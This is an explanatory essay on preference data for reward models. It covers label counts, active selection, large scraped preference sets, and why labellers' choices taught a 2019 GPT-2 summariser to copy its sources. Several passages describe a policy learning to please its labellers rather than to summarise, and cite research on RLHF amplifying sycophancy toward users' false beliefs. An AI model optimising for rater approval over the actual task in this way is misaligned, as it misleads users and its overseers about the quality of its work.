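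| Change | Reddit summaries | WebGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many comparisons | +1.1 points | +1.8 points |
| Twice as many parameters | +1.8 points | +0.4 points |

Sustaining these gains requires rapidly increasing numbers of comparisons. Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, add about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, the next 3.3 points would require 512,000 comparisons. For summaries, doubling the size of the model helped about as much as tripling the labels. For WebGPT, doubling the comparisons helped more than doubling the model size four times, although Nakano and colleagues describe their trends with model size as noisier.

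Accuracy cannot reach 100% because labellers disagree. On news articles, which it had never trained on, the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched each other 66.9% of the time. A reward model can, however, predict labellers' choices better than labellers predict each other's. For example, if every labeller independently picks the better summary 79% of the time, two labellers will agree on 67% of pairs, but a model that always picks the better summary will match a labeller on 79%.

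Accuracy is only useful if it leads to better outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a policy:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the starting model's responses, K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Data limits the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves only as √(2 log N). Even a perfect ranking of those responses would therefore bring gains that grow slowly with M. The formula also implies that researchers should let the policy move further from the starting model as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

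To test the prediction, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of the comparisons it labelled. They used these smaller models for best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest true score reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. On the square-root curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 improves the score as much as increasing it from 20,000 to about 89,000. The results followed the same shape, though less closely, when a third of the labels were reversed at random.

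The result is probably better evidence about how many prompts are needed than about how many labels each prompt needs. The team always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The derivation also assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another, but a reward model is useful because it generalises between similar texts.

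### What the early systems used

By 2022, labels had to cover many tasks. A team of 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, using prompts that asked for stories, ideas, rewrites, answers and much else (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Anthropic trained its assistant that year on open-ended conversations.

| System | Human judgements | What one judgement was |
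|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | 700 per task | Better of two video clips |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 per game | Better of two video clips |
| Style tasks, 2019 | 2,500 to 20,000 per policy | Best of four continuations |
| Summaries, 2019 | 15,000 to 60,000 per policy | Best of four summaries |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | Better of two summaries |
| WebGPT, 2021 | About 21,500, with 16,000 used for training | Better of two answers, or a tie |
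| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Order of four to nine outputs |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 160,000 | Better of two replies |

The middle column mixes units. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, a choice among four at most two, and a full ranking of nine at most about 18. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but these pairs overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

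Projects also counted labels differently. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each and included the repeated answers in their totals, so 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 questions. The time each label took varied even more. Labellers compared a pair of Atari clips in seconds, while the 2020 summary comparisons took thousands of hours in total, or roughly two minutes or more each.

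A large dataset can also contain few judgements per task if it covers many tasks. About 4% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's preference data asked for a summary. If that share held for all 33,000 prompts, the reward model was trained on about 1,400 rankings of summaries, far fewer than the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for that task.

### Choosing which pairs to label

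If some comparisons are much more informative than others, researchers can collect fewer labels by choosing those. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had every model predict the labeller's choice for each pair, and sent labellers the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

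If the three models give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the existing data don't settle which clip people prefer, so a label should help. If all three give it 50%, the variance is zero and the pair stays unlabelled, because every model predicts that people have no clear preference.

Christiano and colleagues found that choosing the pairs on which the three models disagreed most made performance worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a "crude approximation" and say that pairs should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information. The models may be uncertain about a pair even if labelling it would not improve the policy. For example, they may disagree most about bizarre clips that the policy will soon stop producing, which leaves fewer labels for ordinary behaviour. Three models also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

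Ziegler and colleagues suggested active selection for future batches but did not try it. More recently, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) reported needing far fewer labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, with an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to its reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the system requested a label for the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

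Asghari and colleagues' system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match an offline system trained on 200,000. They put the efficiency gains of earlier methods at two to five times. Their own tenfold gain comes from both selecting comparisons and collecting them online, with the reward model and language model updated after every 64 choices. They also predict that a million choices would match a billion offline ones, but they get this thousandfold gain by extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

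The labeller in these experiments was another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final results. Its labels had no errors from fatigue or confusion, whereas people may find the selected pairs harder than random ones, which would add noise and reduce the saving in labels. Two smaller projects also leave open how well such methods work with human labellers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a selection method with a proven guarantee on the number of labels it needs, and tests it on existing preference datasets and synthetic data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports more accurate reward models when labels are scarce, but it also used a substitute for human labellers.

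### Millions of comparisons

Other researchers have used preference data that already exists. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. This gave them 15 million pairs, on which they trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers with planted errors and answers that were well written but irrelevant. On questions with a correct answer, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones. Scores on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Their models became more neutral about style as training went on, while some of the people and AI systems behind the subjective tests favoured longer or richer answers.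 If they are right, a falling score might partly reflect a bias in the test.

The team still needed paid labellers, but the forum data let it get better results from the same number of their judgements. Starting from the forum-trained model improved results when the team continued training on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The gains were larger when human data was scarce, exceeding 10% on some tests. Training on forum data is a second kind of pretraining, and it reduces the need for new labels in the same way as the first.

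The source of the data mattered even when the datasets were the same size. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a reward model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so limiting the data to one subject lowered the score less than switching to Reddit or Quora.

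Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared the effects of data quality and quantity more directly. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, many labelled by AI models, and kept 26 million after checking. People verified a small part under a strict protocol, and language models used those examples to judge the rest. In tests on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

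The reward model kept improving as the team added more checked pairs, and it improved most when they added the most. The team also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the 26 million, which raised the average score across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues changed only how people did the checking. Labellers' work raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points when they saw just the conversation and two responses, and by 3.2 points when the same labellers also had search engines, AI assistants and guidelines written for each example.

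## Why did labellers' choices teach a summariser to copy?

The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 copied most of its sentences word for word from the source. The researchers had not built in a copying mechanism, as some earlier summarisation projects had, and their instructions did not ask labellers to favour copied text. But the labellers' choices did favour it, and training on those choices taught the model to copy.

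### The experiment

The researchers used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles, each with a reference summary taken from the news site's highlights. TL;DR, named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", contains Reddit posts with short summaries by their writers. The researchers cut each text to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end and let GPT-2 continue for up to 75 tokens. Each summary had to reach a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens, and any that failed to do so during training got a fixed score of −1.

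Labellers picked the best of four summaries under the instructions described earlier, which required them to reject information that was not in the source. The version for news also required them to reject quotations that did not appear verbatim in the article. Neither version mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues also refer to a penalty for redundancy in the main text of their paper, but the printed instructions contain none. The researchers also gave Scale AI about 100 example comparisons of their own, so labellers had more than the written rules to guide them.

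The main policy, called the preference-trained policy here, started from the pretrained GPT-2 and learned from 60,000 comparisons, without using the reference summaries. For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised policy to imitate the reference summaries, and a combined policy that began with this supervised training and then learned from 60,000 comparisons. They also tested lead-3, a rule that takes the first three sentences of the source.

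OpenAI's own account of the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of sentences in each set of summaries that were not in the source. The table converts these figures to copying rates and shows how many summaries out of 30 the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement.

| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
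|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised policy | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preference-trained policy | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Combined policy | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People (reference summaries) | 1.1% | 3.3% | not counted | not counted |

In one published sample, the writer of a Reddit post had enjoyed the early seasons of a television series and complained at length about the seventh. The writer's own summary covered all seven seasons and ended by condemning the last. The preference-trained policy skipped the post's three-word opening, copied the next four sentences and stopped before the complaint. Every statement in its summary was true, but a reader would have missed the point of the post. The supervised policy produced a short, original summary, "10/10 would watch again", but it was wrong.

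### Skipping the preamble

The preference-trained policy rarely copied a source's opening words when they were a greeting, filler or a label. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28.3% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "okay". For news articles, the rate was 77.6% overall and 1.4% when the first three words included a colon, which usually marks a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues therefore called their policies "smart copiers".

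Labellers may have had little to do with the summariser's tendency to skip preambles when copying. The starting model, which had seen no comparisons, copied the opening words of 10.4% of news articles but only 1.0% of those with a preamble. On Reddit, the corresponding rates were 1.3% and zero. A reward model that gave every copied sentence the same bonus would make all of them more probable in the same proportion, so copied preambles would stay rare. There were also only 297 news articles with preambles, so the rates of 1.0% and 1.4% correspond to three and four articles. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show that their reward model had learned anything cleverer than to reward copying.

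### What labellers preferred

To test the policies, the researchers took 1,024 texts from each dataset and had three labellers choose between the summaries of each text. The table gives the share of texts on which the majority preferred the summary named first.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained policy over starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Preference-trained policy over supervised policy | 97% | 80% |
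| Preference-trained policy over combined policy | 80% | 74% |
| Preference-trained policy over reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Preference-trained policy over lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 over reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 over combined policy | 75% | 85% |

Both losses to lead-3 are larger than the sampling error of about three points. Labellers liked the policy somewhat less than lead-3, which can be written in one line of code, even after 60,000 comparisons and two million episodes of training.

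Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, a result that worried Ziegler and colleagues. The labellers who judged this final test came from the same company and followed the same instructions as those whose choices had trained the reward model. If both groups shared a mistaken preference, the policy would have learned it and the judges would have rewarded it. The result therefore shows that the policy learned to please these labellers, but not whether it learned to summarise.

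### Copying as an easy way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying, one based on accuracy and one on the speed of checking. In the accuracy explanation, the starting model copied occasionally and usually made things up when it did not. Labellers were told to reject invented information, so when one of the four summaries contained copied sentences, it was often the safest choice. The reward model reads the source and the summary together, so it could learn that labellers preferred repeated text. The policy then copied more, labellers saw more copied summaries, and their choices among these were used in later rounds of reward-model training.

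The accuracy counts fit this explanation well. Each count covers only 30 summaries, so the margins are wide. For Reddit, the 95% range is about 70% to 95% for the preference-trained policy and 14% to 44% for the supervised policy. Even so, the two policies' ranges do not overlap for either Reddit or news. The supervised policy had learned to reword but often did so incorrectly, swapping names or merging sentences into claims that the source did not make. A careful labeller with unlimited time might well have preferred a copied summary to one with such errors.

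The explanation's weakness is that it should not apply to summaries written by people. According to OpenAI, the researchers found the reference summaries accurate and thought they captured the overall message better than the copied ones. Labellers still chose lead-3 over the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

Later evidence supports the labellers' choices on news. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers they had trained closely to rate news summaries, and lead-3 again scored higher than the references, with 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. This surprised the researchers, so they reviewed a sample of 143 judgements themselves. In 20 of them, labellers had put lead-3 ahead by three points or more. Thirteen of these 20 references left out a key point, probably because news sites write highlights for people who have already seen the headline. Ten contained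 information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably.

These were the most lopsided cases, so they overstate how bad a typical reference was, but they show that people can prefer lead-3 for good reasons. In the 2019 experiment, cutting the articles to 500 tokens may have made the references look worse, because a reference could mention something from the removed text, and a labeller would have had to treat it as invented.

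Length also affected the ratings, since longer summaries cover more. Lead-3 was about 50% longer than the references in the 2020 ratings. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, its score fell to 5.68, which removed about four-fifths of its advantage over them. Ziegler and colleagues made no such adjustment. Their preference-trained policy had to write at least 55 tokens, while one Reddit writer's entire summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Labellers could prefer three coherent sentences to that summary without relying on a shortcut.

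### Copying as something quick to check

The other explanation is that labellers chose summaries that copied the text because they were quicker to check. Checking a copied sentence only requires finding it in the text, while checking a reworded one requires finding the passage behind each claim and deciding whether the two mean the same thing. OpenAI states as fact that labellers "want to work as quickly as possible", but neither the paper nor the company's account gives any timings or interviews to support this, so the explanation remains a plausible inference from the labellers' choices.

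More recent work makes this inference more plausible. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding a settled opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever was easiest to notice. They argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements, which may depend on surface wording that a model should not learn. In two datasets of human judgements about AI responses, they found that inconsistency was systematic and did not cancel out. Removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority judgement on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But judgements of harm depend much more on values than judgements of summaries do, and they expect preferences to be more stable where one output is clearly better.

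Labellers' rankings broadly followed the copying rates. Lead-3, which copies everything, came first, followed by the preference-trained policy and then the combined policy. But labellers evidently also cared which sentences a summary copied. On news, the preference-trained policy copied 97.5% of its sentences, so a labeller looking only for copying would have had almost no reason to prefer lead-3, yet lead-3 won 60% of the time. On Reddit, where the difference in copying was much larger, lead-3 won only 55%. News articles tend to put the main facts first, which would help lead-3 there. The first sentences are also the easiest to find again, so labellers may have preferred lead-3 on news for its content, because it was quick to check, or both.

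Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people chose whichever of two Reddit summaries shared more of its phrasing with the post. When both summaries came from the same supervised model, labellers chose the one that copied more 58% of the time. The researchers, who had no reason to hurry and did not want a model that copied, chose it 62% of the time, with a standard error of about four points. A mild preference for copied phrasing therefore does not require careless labellers. When the summaries came from the team's best policy, labellers chose the one that copied more only 53% of the time. This drop would be expected if labellers mainly treated copying as a sign of accuracy, since that sign matters less once a model can reword reliably.

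The Reddit results are the strongest evidence that the 2019 labellers were taking a shortcut. They preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of a post, to the reference summary 97% of the time, whereas simple copied baselines did poorly on Reddit in the 2020 evaluations. Part of this difference must come from the references, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed posts whose references were very short or very long. The accuracy of copied text is probably enough to explain how the copying began and why the policy beat the supervised model. It doesn't easily explain the 97% preference, which seems to require some mixture of quick checking, poor references and length. To separate these causes, researchers would have had to time labellers as they chose between copied and reworded summaries of equal length and accuracy, which Ziegler and colleagues did not do.

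### Noise or a shared habit?

If labellers share a habit that the researchers don't, they will agree with each other more often than with the researchers. To measure this, Ziegler and colleagues had two of the paper's authors answer 100 questions from each of two tasks, all of which five labellers had already answered. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same output out of four.

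| Pair | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the rates at which authors agreed with labellers. In the table, these are the rates for two labellers.)

Labellers agreed with the authors slightly more than with each other when judging cheerfulness, as would be expected if they were trying to do the same job as the authors but less carefully. They agreed with each other more than with the authors when judging summaries.

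A simple model of noise makes the comparison more exact. Suppose labellers judge just as the authors do, except that with probability g they guess at random. Their agreement with an author then exceeds the 25% chance level by (1 − g) times as much as the authors' agreement with each other does. For two labellers, the factor is (1 − g)². The excess for an author and a labeller should therefore be the geometric mean of the other two:

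expected agreement = 25 + √( (labellers − 25) × (authors − 25) )

For cheerfulness this gives 25 + √(13 × 37), or about 47%, close to the observed 44%. For summaries it gives 25 + √(21 × 36), or about 52%, well above the observed 38%. Random guessing can explain the cheerfulness labels, but the summary labels also seem to reflect something that the labellers shared with each other but not with the authors.

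With 100 questions, one standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range around the 38% is wide, from roughly 28% to 48%. If the errors are independent, the shortfall from 52% is about two and a half standard errors. That is suggestive, but it rests on only two authors. The plain difference between 46% and 38% is weaker evidence, at about one and a half standard errors.

The table doesn't identify the habit either. All 100 questions showed summaries from the starting model, which copied fewer than one sentence in 25, so most questions probably contained no fully copied sentence. Labellers may also have shared a preference for longer summaries, or a different idea of which points mattered.

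Scale AI's quality control could have spread a preference for copied text. The company first taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' work and removed those who often answered differently. This catches people who click at random, but if the trusted labellers favoured copied text, freelancers who judged summaries on their merits would have failed more of the tests. Scale sometimes also checked freelancers against the authors' own answers, but used only a small number of these.

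### How training amplifies a mild preference

A weak preference for copying among labellers would have been enough to make the policy copy nearly all the time. Suppose labellers choose a copied summary over an equally good reworded one 60% of the time. This would happen if a fifth of them always picked the copied summary and the rest split evenly, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. In a question with one copied summary and three reworded ones, the Bradley–Terry scores for this preference would give the copied summary 33% of the choices, compared with 25% if labellers had no preference, and hardly anyone reading through the labels would notice the difference.

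*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stress and distress among labellers bias their judgements. Its arithmetic applies to any habit. If a fraction f of judgements shift by δ in the same direction, the average preference shifts by f × δ. When labellers' judgements are correlated, for instance because they share an employer and working conditions, the shift stays the same size but becomes harder to measure.

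The effect on the policy follows from the formulas for the reward model and the best policy. A reward model that fits the 60% preference exactly must separate the two scores by

r(copied) − r(reworded) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

or 0.41 when rounded. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β). With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news, the odds of a copied summary therefore rise by a factor of

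exp(0.405 / 0.1) ≈ 58

If the starting model copies 10% of the time, its odds of copying are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 58 gives about 6.4 to 1, so the best policy copies about 86% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general version of this. When a share p of people prefer one of two outputs, training multiplies the odds of that output over the other by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Here that is 1.5^10. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. With an 80–20 split and β at 0.1, a policy that started with even odds would produce the less popular output about once in a million attempts.

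The next table applies the formula to a starting model that copies 10% of the time. The last column uses the β that Ziegler and colleagues chose for Reddit posts.

| Labellers choose the copied summary | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% of the time | 11% | 27% | 86% |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 86% | over 99.99% |

The same arithmetic helps when the majority is right, and Slocum and colleagues compare it to a majority vote that removes noise. But the formula works the same way whether the majority is responding to quality or to copying.

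The size of the rise also depends on how often the starting model already shows the behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for it in a study of models that agree with users' false beliefs. With s for the starting share of outputs that show a given behaviour, and their symbols adapted to the ones used here, the share changes by

change = s(1 − s) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

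where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the outputs with and without the behaviour, and Z is its average over all outputs. In the copying example, s is 0.1, m₁ is 58, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 6.7, which gives a change of about 76 points and takes the share from 10% to 86%.

The formula averages exponentials, so the highest scores count for much more than the rest. A few excellent reworded summaries could outweigh many copied ones, even if the copies scored better on average.

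Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling amplifies behaviour in a similar way. If a tenth of outputs are copied and copied summaries always score higher than reworded ones, the best of 16 will be copied whenever at least one of the 16 is, which happens 81% of the time.

### Where the calculation simplifies

The example assumes that summaries differ only in whether they copy, and that every copied summary has the same advantage. Real summaries also vary in accuracy, coverage and length, any of which could cancel or increase the effect. The example also assumes that the reward model reproduces labellers' preferences exactly, that those preferences stay constant, and that training reaches the best policy for a fixed reward model. Training did not reach that policy in the sentiment-classifier test, and the summarisation runs had no fixed reward model.

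The amount of copying also depends on the scale of the scores, which Ziegler and colleagues normalised to a variance of 1. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, rescaling would halve the gap to 0.20. The odds of copying would then rise about eightfold instead of 58-fold, and the 10% copying rate would rise to 46%. If the original standard deviation were below 1, rescaling would widen the gap and increase the copying.

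Based on the measured copying rates, the odds that a sentence was copied rose about 430-fold on news and 64-fold on Reddit between the starting model and the preference-trained policy. Under the formula, with the values of β that the researchers used, a 65% preference for copying would be enough to produce the rise on news, and a 53% preference the rise on Reddit. These figures are only illustrative because they treat sentences as if they were whole summaries, but they suggest that the preference did not have to be strong.

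The combined policy fits the formula badly. It was trained with comparisons starting from the supervised policy, which copied about as often as the original starting model on Reddit and twice as often on news. A similar preference for copying should have produced a similar rise in copying. Instead, the odds of copying only about doubled on both datasets, and labellers preferred the policy that copied more. The rise may have been smaller because supervised training had made long copied passages very improbable, even though the supervised policy still copied the occasional short sentence. Training may also have stopped well before it reached the best policy, and with one run per setting, chance could account for part of the difference.

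## Was the copying a labelling failure, and did better labelling end it?

Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor labels had limited their summariser. Online data collection had made labellers hard to supervise, and the researchers did not notice in time that labellers were rewarding copied text. Six of the paper's eight authors then worked on the 2020 summariser of Stiennon and colleagues, which tested this diagnosis with much more careful labelling. The new summariser reworded its sources, but the team had also changed the model, its starting point, the texts and the length of the summaries, so better labelling may not explain the improvement.

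### What the researchers changed

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Online | Large batches |
| Labellers | Scale AI's freelancers, supervised by Scale | Hired through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, supervised by the researchers |
| Pay | Not reported | By the hour |
| Options in a comparison | Four, all written by the model | Two, with a human-written summary in about 44% of pairs |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
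| Starting point of the main policy | Pretrained model | Supervised model |
| Training texts | Reddit posts and news articles | Reddit posts only |
| Summary length | 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |

The team dropped news articles from training because copying works so well on them. An existing supervised model that copied extensively had already beaten the reference summaries, as had lead-3, a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

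The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early hires before writing instructions for a larger group. During paid training, new labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing, although the speed requirement must have put some pressure on them.

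Before seeing a post, labellers read each summary of it and wrote down what they took the summary to mean. They then compared the two summaries with the post and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. This order makes it harder to judge a summary just by finding its sentences in the source, because the labeller has already noticed whether it makes sense without the post. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labellers. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and fired the weakest performers.

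The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The published excerpt of the instructions does not mention copying, and the last criterion, that a summary be written in the same style as the post, would slightly favour it. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

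### Did labellers now judge as the researchers did?

On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points). Chance agreement on pairs is 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures, which came from four-way choices.

The noise formula used on the 2019 labels allows a fairer comparison. On the same kind of pairs, two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time and two researchers 73.4%. If labellers had judged as the researchers did, apart from some random guessing, a labeller and a researcher should have agreed

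50 + √(18.6 × 23.4) ≈ 71% of the time

The observed rate, 77.7% before rounding, is about 7 points higher than the formula predicts. In 2019, it was 14 points lower. The 2020 excess is a little over two standard errors and may be due only to a difference in difficulty between the sets of pairs. Still, there is no sign of a habit that labellers shared with each other but not with the researchers. The test would not detect a habit that both groups had.

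Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably unavoidable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and gave the same preference only 68% of the time.

Two results are evidence against label quality being the bottleneck. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labellers who agreed with them less, the reward model did not improve, and keeping low-confidence labels worked better than discarding them. However, all these labellers had passed the training, so the results are only weak evidence about labels as poor as those of 2019 may have been.

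### How much the new policies copied

Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was about 70%, or about 65% after adjusting for length. Labellers had preferred the 2019 policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though that model was much smaller, so the later labellers were probably stricter, the later human-written summaries were better, or both.

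The researchers measured copying by calculating the percentage of adjacent word pairs in each summary that also appeared in the source in the same order. A fully copied summary would score close to 100%.

| Summaries from | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, 6.7 billion | 61.4% | 76.2% |
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Preference-trained policy, 1.3 billion | 53.3% | 64.8% |
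| Supervised model, 6.7 billion | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| Preference-trained policy, 6.7 billion | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| People (reference summaries) | not reported | 36.8% |

The supervised models and policies in the table had trained only on Reddit data. The 2019 figures count whole sentences, so they cannot be compared directly with those in the table, but no model in the table comes close to copying nearly everything.

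Preference training made the smaller model copy slightly more and the larger one slightly less. Both models learned from the same comparisons, so labelling cannot explain this difference. The larger model may be better at rewording without making mistakes, but the smaller model also moved further from its starting point, which may also have contributed.

The table also counts against a simple account of how copying spreads. Labellers in 2020 still chose the summary that copied more 58% of the time when both came from the smaller supervised model. If they had valued copying for its own sake, the amplification formula, with the β of 0.05 used in 2020, would multiply the odds of copying by

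(0.58 / 0.42)^20 ≈ 640

Copying barely changed. More likely, labellers valued something that tended to accompany copying, such as accuracy, and the new policies could achieve it without copying. On news, labellers showed no preference for copying. When the larger supervised model had written both summaries, they picked the one with more copied text 49.6% of the time.

### Were the 2019 labellers right about the references?

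On Reddit posts, copied opening sentences mostly did not make good summaries. The 2020 paper gives ratings for three posts where one of the summaries was the post's first two sentences. All three copied summaries scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but only 3, 1 and 2 overall, while the human-written summaries scored 6, 6 and 7. One copied summary contained only a greeting and the news that the writer had been happily dating for a year, although the post was a complaint about how much time the boyfriend spent on a video game.

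The 2019 reference summaries were worse than the 2020 ones, which makes the earlier labellers' choices easier to defend. Stiennon and colleagues cut their dataset from about 288,000 posts to 123,000, mainly by removing posts whose summaries were too short or too long. The removed summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average under their reward model.

That difference is too small to explain the 2019 result. The larger reward model preferred lead-3 to the cleaned references 44% of the time. Lowering every reference's score by 0.5 would raise this to about 56%, far below the 97% found in 2019. This estimate is rough, because it uses a reward model in place of labellers and an average can hide some terrible summaries, but it suggests that poor references explain only a small part of the preference for copied openings on Reddit.

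On news, the 2019 labellers were right to rank lead-3 above the references, since carefully trained labellers did the same. For example, one article reported that a Dutch firm had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference described what the robots were made of and who created them, but left out the firm and the event. The reference scored 3 overall, and lead-3 scored 7.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Lead-3 beat the references by 0.69 points in the 2020 ratings, but about 0.5 of that came from the 20 most lopsided of the 143 judgements that the researchers reviewed. Adjusting for length also shrinks the gap. Shortening lead-3 to the references' length removes about four-fifths of it, while lengthening the references instead, at the 0.14 points per 100 characters found for them, removes only about a third.

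None of this shows that labellers were right to prefer lead-3 89% of the time, as they did on news in 2019. The 2020 labellers scored the summaries instead of choosing a winner, and in most of the reviewed cases the two scores were within two points of each other.

### A second reward model for news

At about the same time as the 2019 project, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019) also learned a reward for summaries from human judgements. They used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale, for a total of 12,500 judgements. The learned reward had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average ratings, compared with at most 0.29 for ROUGE.

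Böhm and colleagues used this reward to train two summarisers. The first could only select whole sentences, and five people gave its summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3 on 30 articles. The second selected sentences and had a separate component reword them. Three people gave its summaries an average of 2.20 on 20 other articles, up from 1.75 when the same system was trained on ROUGE. The gap between 2.52 and 2.20 is only suggestive, because the second group also had to consider grammar and faithfulness to the source. Böhm and colleagues blamed the lower score on repetition and factual errors. In one case, the system attributed the boxer Pacquiao's promise to be on time to his opponent, Mayweather.

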